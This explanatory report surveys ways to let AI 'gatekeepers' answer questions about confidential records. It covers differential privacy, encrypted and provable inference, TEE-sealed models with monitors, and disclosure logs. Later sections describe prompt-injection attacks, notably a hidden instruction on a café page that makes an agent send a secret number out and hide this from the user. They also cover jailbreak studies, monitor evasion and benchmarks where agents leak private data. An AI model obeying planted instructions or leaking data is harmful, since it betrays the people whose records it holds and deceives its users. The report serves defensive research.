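Differential privacy works well for statistics about many people but badly for small groups. The usual way to protect a total is to cap each person's contribution and add random noise in proportion to the cap. If sick days count only up to 40 per person, the standard method at ε = 0.1 adds noise with an average size of 40/0.1 = 400 days. That makes the total for 40 workers useless, since the true figure was 212, but it is an error of about 0.2% for a company with 40,000 workers and 212,000 sick days.

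It also limits cumulative leakage. Under basic composition, the ε values of separate answers add up because the factors multiply. Fifty answers at ε = 0.1 give a total ε of 5, and the bound on the ratio rises from about 1.1 to about 148 (1.105 multiplied by itself 50 times). If someone believes there is a 1% chance that a particular person's record is in the data, one answer can raise this to 1.1% at most, but fifty answers could raise it to 60%.

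That total is a worst case, and more refined accounting gives a somewhat lower one in exchange for a tiny chance that the bound fails. Either way, the designers can set a budget for ε and count every answer against it. If the budget covers all recipients together, they can't exceed it by pooling their answers. But once it runs out, the gatekeeper has to refuse any further question, however good the reason for asking it.

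A more basic difficulty for compliance checks is that differential privacy hides the influence of one record, while an inspector often wants to know about exactly one company. If the company's whole log counts as the protected record, a yes-or-no answer at ε = 0.1 can be right only about 52.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The method can protect the workers or customers who appear in a company's records, but it can't protect the company from the question the inspector is entitled to ask. The limit available for that question is cruder: the parties fix the questions and their number, and *k* yes-or-no answers reveal at most *k* bits.

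### Why free text has no such limit by default

The proof for the noisy total depends on knowing how far one person's data can move the answer, and on adding enough noise to mask that change. Neither condition holds when a language model writes a reply. A single email can change the whole reply. If a shift supervisor writes in one email that a valve "is dripping again", the model might quote those words, which it would almost never have produced without that email. The ratio in the definition then has no useful upper bound. Language models choose their words partly at random, but nobody has matched that randomness to the influence of any one record.

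Free text can also carry a lot of information. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a reply of 100 tokens could carry up to about 1,660 bits, and ten bits were enough to find the lithium. Most replies reveal far less than 1,660 bits about the records, but nobody can prove this for a particular reply or tell from a log of past replies how much of the budget is left.

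### A model that reads, and a fixed program that releases

A language model can still read the private data if a fixed computation controls what information is released. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Google has in production. It lets Google learn how people use AI features without seeing what any of them said. In one example, Google wanted to know which topics people record with its Recorder app.

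1. A phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use.
2. A key server, which runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), gives the decryption keys only to those programs, which also run in TEEs.
3. Gemma, a small Google language model, reads one transcript at a time and assigns it to a topic. The software resets the model after each transcript.
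4. A fixed program counts the transcripts in each topic, limits how much any one upload can contribute, and adds noise.
5. Google's analysts receive the noisy counts.

The access policy doesn't specify the model's prompt, but the privacy guarantee holds for any prompt. Even if an analyst told the model to file Alice's transcript under a topic that nobody else uses, the noise would hide whether it was there. If the model misreads a transcript or follows hostile instructions inside it, the counts will be less accurate but just as private. The guarantee requires only that the model handle each upload separately. Testing couldn't give the same assurance about a model that writes its own replies.

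The key server also records which uploads the system has already used. An operator who restarted the server to wipe this record and get a fresh privacy budget would also destroy the decryption keys.

The fixed part has to be right in every detail, as an attack that Cheu and colleagues describe shows. Google's system uses the data to set its cap on contributions, at the 83rd percentile of the number of groups that each upload contributes to. Suppose it calculated this percentile exactly. Alice's upload contributes either to the group "normal" alone or to both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker mixes it with 82 fake uploads that contribute to one group and 17 that contribute to two. Alice's count is then the 83rd smallest of 100, so the cap is 1 or 2 depending on her secret. Hiding the cap wouldn't help, because the amount of noise depends on it and the attacker can measure the noise.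 The system therefore chooses the cap with a differentially private method as well.

The guarantee covers each upload separately, not everything a person uploads, so by basic composition someone with 30 uploads gets a weaker guarantee, with ε 30 times as large. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the guarantee cover other units, such as everything one user uploads in a week. The system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels such as the length of encrypted data or the timing of the programs. Users also have to trust the maker of the TEE hardware.

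Within these limits, the system can report which topics are common among many recordings. It can't reveal what Alice recorded, give an exact count for a small group, or reliably detect something that happened only once. It therefore may not help an inspector find out whether a plant manager knew about a leak, since the answer may depend on a single event.

### Running the language model under encryption

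A language model is itself a computation, so the parties could agree on one and run it entirely with cryptography. They could then use the model's understanding of language without anyone seeing the records, but this is currently extremely slow.

*Cachemir* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model that was already small when Meta released it in 2024, takes 1.61 minutes per token under homomorphic encryption. A reply of 100 tokens would take over two and a half hours. *ROSETTA* (2026) is faster by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and takes between 1.3 and 6.8 minutes per token on a GPU, depending on the model and the length of the text. A gatekeeper that answers only "yes" or "no" has to generate only one token, but it also has to read the records. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 366 seconds to process an input of 128 tokens on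 one Nvidia H100. At that rate, a dozen emails totalling 3,000 tokens would take more than two hours.

Multi-party computation is no better for models of this size. Allen and colleagues put the time at about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B. *FuseFSS* (2026) processes 128 tokens in three seconds, but with BERT-large, a much smaller model from 2018, and the two servers have to exchange 2.4 gigabytes of data to do so.

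Proofs that a model ran correctly are much closer to being practical. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. According to Solberg's *Sable* (2026), FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) puts the proving time at 71 to 93 times the ordinary running time. Solberg's own system proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents, but the proof isn't zero-knowledge.

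For a single important question, 90 times the normal cost may be acceptable. But FlashProve hides the model's weights, and Song notes that it makes no provision for hidden prompts. A gatekeeper has to hide the records it reads, while its model can be public. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide inputs in principle, so the lack of support for hidden prompts looks like an engineering gap.

Both systems also prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. Solberg found that the whole-number version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A proof that the agreed model ran correctly doesn't show that its answer was right, and would still be valid if the model mistook a dripping valve for routine maintenance.

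### When the check needs a person or a laboratory

Some checks can't run entirely on a computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes an AI system that reads an employee's medical records and concludes that the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer wants to know that the conclusion is correct but shouldn't see the records. To check it, a physician has to judge those same records.

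Chiesa and colleagues call the outside source an oracle, written *f*. It could be a physician, a laboratory test or a website. The AI system is the prover. It holds private data *w* and publishes a conclusion *x*. An agreed checking procedure *D* takes both as input, queries the oracle, and outputs 1 if the conclusion passes the check. The prover has to convince a verifier that some *w* exists for which *D*^*f*(*x*, *w*) = 1. The verifier can also query the oracle, and may take far longer than *D*.

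Their main theorem is that no method does this privately for every such check. This holds even for a weak kind of privacy, in which the verifier may learn a lot about *w* but can't recover all of it or find other data that would pass.

The other example, a company that claims to have a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, shows why. A cheating company could pick a molecule at random and follow the honest procedure, pretending that the tests had gone well. A prospective partner would receive the same messages as from an honest company with a good molecule. The partner could tell the two apart only by testing the molecule, which requires knowing its structure. So any procedure that reliably catches cheats also makes an honest company reveal its trade secret.

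The proof treats the oracle as a random function, so nobody can predict a test result without running the test. Real molecules and physicians are more predictable than that. The theorem rules out a general private method, but a particular check may have some structure that a private method can use. The theorem also doesn't affect ordinary computations, such as comparing 31 signed readings with 50.

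Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two systems argue opposite sides before a judge. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only one knows it, the judge and the other debater together are in the same position as the verifier in the main theorem.

One solution is for the physician to sign each answer together with the question. The AI system then proves in zero knowledge that it holds medical records and a set of signed answers that support the conclusion. The employer can check the proof without asking the physician anything. This works for every oracle and every check, under the standard cryptographic assumption that collision-resistant hash functions exist (functions for which nobody can find two inputs with the same output). In practice, the physician must also see the questions, answer them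 honestly and keep the signing key safe, which brings back the trusted third party, though with a narrower job. At the plant, an independent engineer could judge whether a dripping valve counts as a leak and sign the verdict.

### Questions that nobody can write as a fixed function

Those who prefer a language model can accept all of this and still object that many useful questions can't be reduced to a fixed computation. Duddu and He argue that fixed circuits can handle comparisons, thresholds and exact matches, but not meaning. In one of their examples, two parties want to know which kinds of illicit pattern appear in both of their confidential lists of flagged bank accounts. One list includes a "shell company routing funds" and the other a "front business with pass-through transfers". These describe much the same thing, but a program that looks for identical entries finds no overlap. In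 another example, a physician wants to know whether the symptoms in somebody else's confidential document are consistent with stable angina, a judgment for which nobody has a formula.

Google's system gets around this by letting a model judge meaning and then releasing only statistics, which doesn't help when the question is about one document. Signed verdicts do help in that case, but they need an expert for every judgement, and the reason for replacing the private lawyer with a model was that a model costs less.

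If the questions are fixed in advance, the company also knows what the inspector will never ask. A plant that knows the gatekeeper only compares daily totals with a limit of 50 can send the excess through an unmetered pipe. The evidence might be in an email between two engineers, and finding it would take something that can understand the email.

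## The case for sealing the model in secure hardware and recording each disclosure

A language model could find and understand the email between the two engineers, but the company has reason to keep its emails away from one. The model's operator could read them too, and the model might disclose more than the policy allows. The inspector worries that the operator could swap in another model or edit the answer before sending it.

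A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the records from the operator, and the inspector can use its signatures to check what ran. Researchers who favour this approach handle the model's answers differently. Duddu and He's trusted model environment, published in September 2026, filters each answer before releasing it. CORDE, which Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues described in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* in November 2026, needs no filter but records every disclosure where the data's owner can see it.

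### From a private email to a signed answer

Duddu and He assume that the parties trust neither the server nor one another, but that they all trust the maker of the TEE. Their system would handle the inspector's question about the engineers like this:

1. The company and the inspector encrypt the emails and the question and send them to the server. Only the TEE can decrypt them.
2. A language model reads both and drafts an answer. The designers have trained this model to resist revealing items that the company listed as sensitive, such as names.
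3. A second model, the monitor, checks the draft for those items and for indirect descriptions of them. If it finds nothing, the draft goes out unchanged.
4. If the monitor flags the draft, a paraphraser (another language model) rewrites it without the sensitive item, keeping the answer. If the monitor's verdict is unreadable, the system treats the draft as flagged.
5. The TEE signs statements about what each model received and produced.

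The training in step 2 is called latent adversarial training. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called hidden activations. The training searches for a small change to these numbers that makes the model most likely to reveal the secret, then adjusts the model so that it keeps the secret anyway. Let *x* be the private input, *q* the question, *h* the activations, δ the change to them and θ the model's weights. The training looks for the θ that minimizes the average of

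max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(1 − P_θ(secret | *x*, *q*; *h* + δ)), plus β · KL(P_θ ‖ P_θ₀).

The first term is the penalty for leaking under the worst internal change of size ε or less. The penalty is about 0.01 if the chance of a leak is 1%, and about 2.3 if it is 90%. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from its original behaviour, so that training doesn't prevent leaks by making the model useless. The hope is that a model that withstands the worst internal change will also withstand hostile questions that nobody anticipated. Duddu and He keep the original weights fixed and train only a small add-on with about 2% as many parameters.

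The signed statements in step 5 rely on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from data. One statement contains the fingerprint of the model's weights, and another contains the fingerprint of each private input. A third ties the answer to the weights, the inputs and the model's instructions. The monitor's verdict and the paraphraser's rewrite each get a statement too. Because later statements include the earlier ones, changing a single email or one line of the instructions would invalidate every statement after it.

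The inspector can check this chain without seeing the emails if the company has already published their fingerprints. A gatekeeper whose records grow every day could publish new fingerprints every night. The company could then no longer replace an old email unnoticed, but it could still leave one out on the day it arrived.

### Hiding what the server could observe

An operator who can't read an answer can still measure how long it takes to generate. Language models write one token after another, so a long answer takes longer than a short one. If two banks were comparing lists of suspicious accounts, the operator could estimate from the delay how much the lists had in common. Duddu and He therefore make the model generate a fixed number of tokens every time, 48 for a single question, and remove the padding afterwards. The delay then no longer reveals the answer's length, but answers are limited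 to a few dozen words.

Memory access can also reveal private information. Systems usually answer a question from a large archive by fetching the few records that look most relevant. The operator can't read those records but can see which ones the model fetched, and could learn that one email is relevant to every question about leaks. Duddu and He's system instead reads the whole archive in a fixed order. The model writes a short note on each record, keeping only what is relevant to the question, and answers from the notes. In their tests, an observer who guessed among the accessed records picked a relevant one 63% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 5% of the time with the full scan.

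The full scan also helps the inspector. The company has published a fingerprint of its archive, and the TEE signs a statement that the model went through every record in the archive with that fingerprint, so nobody could have skipped the engineers' email.

But the scan is slow. The models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, so one pass through 100,000 emails would take between two and four days. Duddu and He call scanning larger archives prohibitive. Questions from several recipients can share a pass. With five recipients, sharing cut the overhead per recipient by more than half.

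### How much still leaked

Duddu and He tested three tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about a private document. In the second, several parties each submitted a set of short encyclopedia entries, and the model named the categories that appeared in every set. In the third, it answered questions from a private database of 1,000 passages. They ran each task with Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

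The questions were ordinary, hostile or indirect. An automated attack optimized the hostile ones to extract the sensitive items. The indirect ones asked the model to hint at the items or disguise them. The table gives the share of answers that revealed a sensitive item in any form, as a range across the three models.

| Task | Defence | Ordinary | Hostile | Indirect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
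| Private document | TEE only | 0–2% | 59–100% | 49–66% |
| | with trained model | 6–12% | 12–21% | 19–34% |
| | with monitor and paraphraser too | 0–2% | 1–3% | 2–5% |
| Shared categories | TEE only | 6–21% | 49–100% | 15–64% |
| | with trained model | 9–11% | 9–13% | 10–14% |
| | with monitor and paraphraser too | 2–4% | 2–4% | 3–4% |
| Private database | TEE only | 0–9% | 80–100% | 67–100% |
| | with trained model | 2–14% | 4–23% | 13–89% |
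| | with monitor and paraphraser too | 0–1% | 0–3% | 1–5% |

Secure hardware by itself did almost nothing against a hostile questioner, because it keeps the operator out but still lets the questioner query the model through its normal interface.

The training greatly reduced leakage on hostile questions but sometimes increased it on other kinds. Ministral's leakage on ordinary questions about a document rose from 1% to 12%, and Gemma's on indirect questions to the database rose from 67% to 89%. Duddu and He attribute the second kind of increase to an unintended interaction between defences. Adding the monitor and paraphraser brought every figure down to 5% or less. Duddu and He also tested questions optimized to get past both the monitor and the model, and report that these were not effective once the model was trained.

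The defences reduced accuracy only slightly. On a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer, the full system scored within 0.04 of the undefended model in eight of nine combinations of task and model. Gemma's score on shared categories was the exception, falling from 0.78 to 0.64. On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

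Drafting an answer about a document took about 2 to 3 seconds, the monitor's check took another 8.6 seconds, and a rewrite took 29.4 seconds more. The signatures added less than 0.2% to the time, not counting about a minute at startup to fingerprint the model.

Results would probably be worse in practice, because the test relied on a list of sensitive items made in advance. Duddu and He made the list with Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers. If Presidio missed something, the training didn't protect it, the monitor didn't check for it, and the score didn't count it, so Duddu and He describe their leakage figures as a lower bound. A gatekeeper would need such a list for every new record, and trade secrets are harder to detect automatically because they have no standard format, as phone numbers do.

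Duddu and He also dropped every question whose correct answer overlapped with a sensitive item. This removes the cases where answering conflicts with keeping a secret, which are often the ones an inspector cares about. For example, if an inspector asks when a manager first knew of the leak, the answer is a date, and dates were on the list of sensitive items.

Separate copies of Qwen3-8B served as the monitor and as the judge that decided which answers counted as leaks, so a paraphrase subtle enough to fool the monitor could fool the judge too. A text search for the sensitive items, which needs no judge, also found them in at most 5% of the final answers, but it can't detect paraphrases. When Duddu and He measured the monitor separately, it caught 75% to 98% of the leaks, depending on the task and model.

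Even a low success rate is a risk if the questioner can keep trying. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred questions would be about 95%. The monitor also judges one answer at a time, so it wouldn't notice if ten individually harmless answers together identified a lithium deposit.

### What a signature on an answer proves

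*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that in ordinary remote attestation, the signed report covers the TEE's initial code and configuration, not anything the program reads or writes later. To attest an answer, the program has to include the answer's fingerprint in a statement that the hardware signs.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a simple version for a developer who wants to prove that a particular safety filter checked a chatbot's reply, without revealing how the chatbot works. The filter runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a fingerprint of the filter's code and a fingerprint of the question and reply. The user recomputes both fingerprints and compares them with the signed ones. Jin and colleagues changed the filter's code 10 times,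 the signed statement 100 times and the reply 100 times, and the check detected every change. Generating a reply took 25 to 38% longer than without a TEE, and signing added a tenth of a second.

But Llama Guard 3, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used, recognized only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. The signature was valid whether the filter was right or wrong. They warn developers not to advertise such a proof as a proof of safety. They add that the filter's code has to be public for the check to work, so a dishonest developer can practise against it until something gets through. The same is true of the monitor in Duddu and He's system if its weights are public, as Qwen3-8B's are.

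According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, the code's fingerprint must also be traceable to source code that someone has audited and that others can compile to reproduce the fingerprint. Otherwise the inspector learns only that the program hasn't changed since the last check.

The records can also mislead. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system in which a model in a TEE reads documents from authenticated sources and certifies a claim about their owner. The paper acknowledges that an owner can choose genuine documents that together give a false impression. The company could connect the gatekeeper to the managers' mailboxes but not the engineers', and every signature would still be valid.

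An operator can already rent machines with TEEs from the large cloud companies, but buying attested answers from a leading model is harder. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the four vendors it examined offers inference inside a TEE through its model interface, but estimates that a regulator could require this within two to three years, since the underlying infrastructure exists. Shiina and colleagues mention a confidential service from Microsoft and similar efforts at OpenAI and Anthropic. Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation practically requires an open model and open supporting software, because the parties can't otherwise inspect them. For now, a gatekeeper of this kind would probably use an open-weight model and be somewhat less capable as a result.

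Attacks on the hardware itself are outside the scope of Duddu and He's tests.

### Confine or declare

A filter that stops 97% of leaks still lets 3% through, and the owner doesn't know what was in them. Shiina and colleagues note that a useful AI agent has to send some information out, for example to search the web, and that its provider sometimes needs information to investigate a fault. Under their rule, "confine or declare", anything derived from a user's data, including summaries and search queries, stays inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) unless the system first records its exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. They don't try to decide which disclosures are acceptable.

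Shiina and colleagues designed CORDE for people who use a provider's AI service, but the rule also applies to the chemical plant, with the company in the user's place. Before telling the inspector that one manager knew by 9 March, the gatekeeper would write that statement to the log, with the inspector's name and the reason for the disclosure. It would send the answer only after the log confirmed the entry, and would withhold it if the log didn't respond.

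To enforce this order, CORDE wraps each piece of user data in a software label that names its owner. The functions that send data out accept only labelled data with a confirmed log entry, and each entry allows one transmission to the named recipient. A programmer might still bypass the labels, for instance by saving a secret to a file, so an automatic checker looks for such code and follows calls into outside libraries. The checker went through 41,622 low-level program statements in under eight minutes. It doesn't examine some components, including the software that runs the language model, which somebody has to review separately.

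### How the owner knows that the log is the right one

The operator runs the log, so it could try to tamper with it. Each owner's entries have consecutive numbers. When the company asks for its entries, it sends a fresh random number, and the log signs that number together with the number of the company's latest entry. If that is entry 340, the company must receive entries 1 to 340, each with a valid signature. A missing or altered entry, or an old copy of the log, produces an error.

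A cleverer operator could run two logs, an attack security researchers call a split view. The gatekeeper writes to one, and the operator shows the company the other, which contains only harmless entries. Both logs run the correct software in genuine TEEs, so both pass attestation, and neither has missing entries.

CORDE prevents it by having each log create its own pair of cryptographic keys inside its TEE when it starts. The secret key never leaves the TEE, and the public key identifies the log. The gatekeeper's software is tied to one log for as long as it runs. Before sending any data, the company checks through attestation that the software is genuine and finds out which log it writes to. When the company later reads the log, it checks the signatures against the same public key. The operator's second log has a different key, so its entries fail the check.

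After a restart, the operator could reopen the gap by loading the company's saved conversations into a new copy of the gatekeeper tied to a different log. CORDE therefore encrypts saved conversations and keeps the key with the original log, which releases it only to copies that run the approved software and write to that log. A gatekeeper that holds records for years would need the same protection for its whole archive.

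None of this stops an operator from destroying the log. The company would then see an error instead of a false clean record, but it might not be able to tell sabotage from a crash. The operator could also have the gatekeeper declare a block of encrypted text that only the operator can read. To rule out both possibilities, Shiina and colleagues assume that the operator wants to keep its users' trust and will avoid anything that leaves visible traces.

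### The test and the leaked secret

Shiina and colleagues ran an agent based on Qwen3-32B on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Every call to one of these services crossed the TEE's boundary and needed a declaration. The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44%. The agent behaved identically in both conditions and completed 13% of the tasks in each.

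The overhead is this small partly because the agent was slow. It made about 18.5 calls per task, and the declarations took 0.8 seconds in total. An agent that made the same calls in a tenth of the time would still spend only about 5% of that time on declarations.

The simulated services kept their own record of what they received. All 13,402 requests matched a declaration one to one, including their details. When Shiina and colleagues deliberately made the log fail, the corresponding requests did not go out. These tests cover the paths the agent actually used, and Shiina and colleagues don't present them as a formal proof.

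They also staged a leak with invented data. A user told the agent a confidential reference number and asked it not to send the number to any outside service. Later the user asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address without telling the user. The agent sent it and replied only with the opening hours. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the log contained the outgoing request, including the number, so the user could find out what had happened.

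The user then asked the provider to investigate without revealing the number. A second agent inside the TEE read the saved conversation and traced the request to the web page. Its report left the number out, and CORDE logged the report before the provider received it. The provider got a diagnosis and could show that it had never obtained the number.

The recorded reason for the leak was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit any request the agent ever made, so only the exact contents revealed the leak. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organizations, logs a fingerprint of each request instead of its contents. That keeps secrets out of the log, but a user looking for the reference number would have found only a meaningless string. CORDE's log contains all the sensitive data ever sent out, so it stays encrypted. Only the affected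 user can read it, except that the provider can also read entries addressed to it.

Somebody also has to read the record. At 18.5 declarations per task, a company whose gatekeeper handled 50 requests a day would collect over 900 entries daily. It would probably need another language model to review them, and that model could also make mistakes.

### When a record is enough

Feigenbaum, Hendler and colleagues (2011), in *Accountability and Deterrence in Online Life*, argued that computer security relied too much on prevention. Sometimes people can't tell whether they are entitled to use information until they have seen it. For example, a police officer may need a warrant to tap a line only if the people on it have a certain nationality, which the officer can't know without listening. Rules also have exceptions that no program can verify. In their example, a physician who needs the records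 of another practice's patient in an emergency gives an ID and a brief explanation and gets temporary access, knowing that someone will audit the log. An earlier talk, *Information Accountability*, concluded more broadly that society should be looser about what information people collect and stricter about how they use it.

This reasoning suits a gatekeeper that has to handle unforeseen questions. A strict filter might block an answer that the inspector urgently needs, such as which workers breathed in the solvent. A gatekeeper that could disclose their names, log the reason and be audited would do less harm.

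There is some evidence that detection changes behaviour. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports a trial in which a hospital sent warnings to employees who had opened patient records without permission. The warnings were 95% effective at preventing a repeat. However, the trial wasn't randomized, and the employees could have lost their jobs. It also couldn't show whether detection deters a first breach, because all the employees had already committed one.

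Feigenbaum and colleagues prefer to define someone as accountable under a policy if any violation carries some chance of punishment. A log provides evidence, but the punishment must come from elsewhere. A cloud provider caught reading its customers' data could lose those customers, so CORDE's assumption about the operator is plausible for a provider that wants to stay in business. It is less plausible for a firm close to bankruptcy, or for an employee whom a competitor has paid more than the job is worth.

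Prevention and records can also work together. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) designed a system in which regulators could test AI agents before release. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner model lists the actions the task should require. A monitor inside a TEE then blocks any action that isn't on the list. If an action would send personal data, a judge model describes it using the five parameters of contextual integrity and decides whether European data-protection law or American health-privacy law allows it. For instance, a hospital may send a patient's lab results to an insurer for payment, but it might not be allowed to send them to a marketing firm. As with the monitor in the trusted model environment, tests can measure the judge's accuracy, but nobody has proved it.

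KNOX logs the actions it blocks as well as those it allows, in a signed chain that several regulators can check independently. CORDE's log lets the company see what the gatekeeper disclosed. The inspector at the plant also needs a record of blocked actions, to know what the gatekeeper withheld and how often.

The argument for keeping records is weakest where a single disclosure does all the damage. If a gatekeeper for two rival states revealed where one of them keeps its missiles, that state could learn from the log what was disclosed and to whom. It might then move the missiles, at great expense, but it couldn't reverse the disclosure of a warhead design. The rival might also accept any penalty for a secret that valuable. Such a gatekeeper could still keep a log, but its owners would have to judge the gatekeeper by how well it resists determined attempts to extract secrets.

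## Can a gatekeeper be talked into revealing what it should withhold?

A file server checks a list of permitted users before it opens a file, so if the inspector isn't on the list, rewording the request won't help. A language model has no such step. At the chemical plant, it receives the company's policy, a dozen emails and the inspector's question as one sequence of tokens and predicts what text comes next. Markers show where the policy ends and the question begins, and developers train the model to give the policy more weight. But the model learns this from examples, much as it learns grammar, and nothing outside the model stops it from including a production figure in its answer.

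A refusal is therefore likely but not guaranteed. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) notes that current models disclose sensitive information even when they show that they understand the privacy boundary. The problem is worse for a gatekeeper than for most chatbots, because a gatekeeper has to read the information it must not repeat. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies agents that call outside services, points out that permission to read data doesn't imply permission to pass it on. Software can control what the model is allowed to read, but in Gooen's basic design only the model's judgement limits what it passes on.

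The gatekeeper's judgement about what to disclose can fail in three ways. The model can misjudge an honest request, give in to a hostile recipient, or obey an instruction that somebody planted in the records. The evidence for each is separate, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

### Misjudging an honest request

Most people who question a gatekeeper will ask for something reasonable rather than attack it, and the model will have to leave out of its answer whatever they shouldn't see.

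Huang and colleagues report that GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time on ConfAIde, an early test of this. GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer benchmarks test agents on office work instead of single questions.

*Capable but Careless* gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks involving one person's messages, calendar, to-do list and other applications. For each task, the researchers listed what the agent's message had to include and what it had to leave out. On average, the agents included everything required in 68.8% of tasks and leaked something in 67.9%. Twelve of the 15 leaked something in more than half of the tasks.

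Claude Opus 4.7 was the most careful agent. Among the tasks it attempted, it leaked in 33.3% of those where a forbidden item sat next to a needed one, compared with 12.5% where the material suited one recipient but not another and 9.3% where the request was vague. Email archives contain many such pairs of needed and forbidden items. For example, a message about a dripping valve might give that week's output in the next line.

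In one run, a user asked Opus 4.7 to check the to-do list and send a colleague, Nora, a status update with what remained. The agent sent all twelve entries, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. The request literally covered all twelve, and nobody had told the agent that Nora only wanted to know about work.

The software a model runs in also affects how often it leaks. Guo and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5% of their tasks when it ran in Claude Code, but in 43.6% when it ran in OpenClaw, another agent framework. GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% with OpenClaw and 45.0% with OpenAI's own toolkit. A model's published score may not hold in different software, so a buyer has to test the whole system to know how often a gatekeeper leaks.

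Both benchmarks use tasks that had made other agents leak, so their leak rates can be used to compare agents but not to estimate how often a gatekeeper would leak in normal use. *PrivacyFlow* also reports that its authors know of no earlier benchmark that follows one agent through a series of tasks while its environment keeps changing. A gatekeeper with growing records works under those conditions.

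Agents may also influence each other to disclose more. *Got a Secret?* (2026) found that agents became more likely to share sensitive details after seeing other agents do so. This is a problem for Gooen's idea of having many employees' gatekeepers negotiate over what to reveal about their employer, because one gatekeeper that reveals too much could lead the others to do the same.

Simple instructions help more than these results might suggest. *Capable but Careless* tested a prompt that made the agent identify the recipient and what was appropriate to share with them before it wrote anything. Across three models, leakage among attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the share of tasks that included everything required rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. Earlier work had found that putting a policy in the prompt often failed to change what a model disclosed. This prompt may have worked better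 because it gave the model a procedure to follow, while the earlier ones only stated a rule.

### Giving in to a hostile recipient

The clearest test of whether a model can keep a secret is a contest run in 2024 by SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security. Some teams wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret in its instructions, and other teams tried to extract it. The attackers held more than 137,000 conversations, and every defence failed at least once. The models were GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the result is dated.

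Recent public tests mostly check whether a model refuses to help with weapons or cyberattacks, rather than whether it withholds private data. Testers look for a universal jailbreak, a general way around the model's safety rules. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the institute's testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that for some models this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

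By 2026 the best-protected models had become expensive to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the cheapest to jailbreak, and costs across the four models differed by a factor of more than a hundred. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the separate classifiers that OpenAI also runs.

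A gatekeeper would probably be less well protected than AI models are against biological misuse. Davies reports that testers needed 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were barely more resistant (R² = 0.097, meaning capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), so Davies credits the gains in resistance to engineering investment. AI companies have invested heavily in keeping their models from explaining how to make a pathogen, but nobody has made a similar investment in protecting a particular chemical plant's production figures, which a general classifier would label harmless.

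Duddu and He's trials, which used actual secrets, support this: without added defences, small models gave them up in response to most hostile questions.

The parties can fully attest only an open model, but Davies found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. An attacker with a copy of the model can practise on it privately for as long as they like, and the gatekeeper's log will record only the final attempt.

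### Obeying instructions planted in the records

A hostile instruction already in the records, like the one on the café's web page in Shiina and colleagues' demonstration, can get a gatekeeper to reveal what it should withhold even if the recipient says nothing hostile.

Ordinary companies also plant instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

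Continuous updating makes the problem worse. A fixed set of documents can be screened once, but if the plant's gatekeeper takes in every new email, anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to its records. A competitor could do this without permission to query the gatekeeper. The planted text stays in the archive until an unrelated question brings it up. The inspector who asks that question may be honest, so checking the inspector's identity doesn't help.

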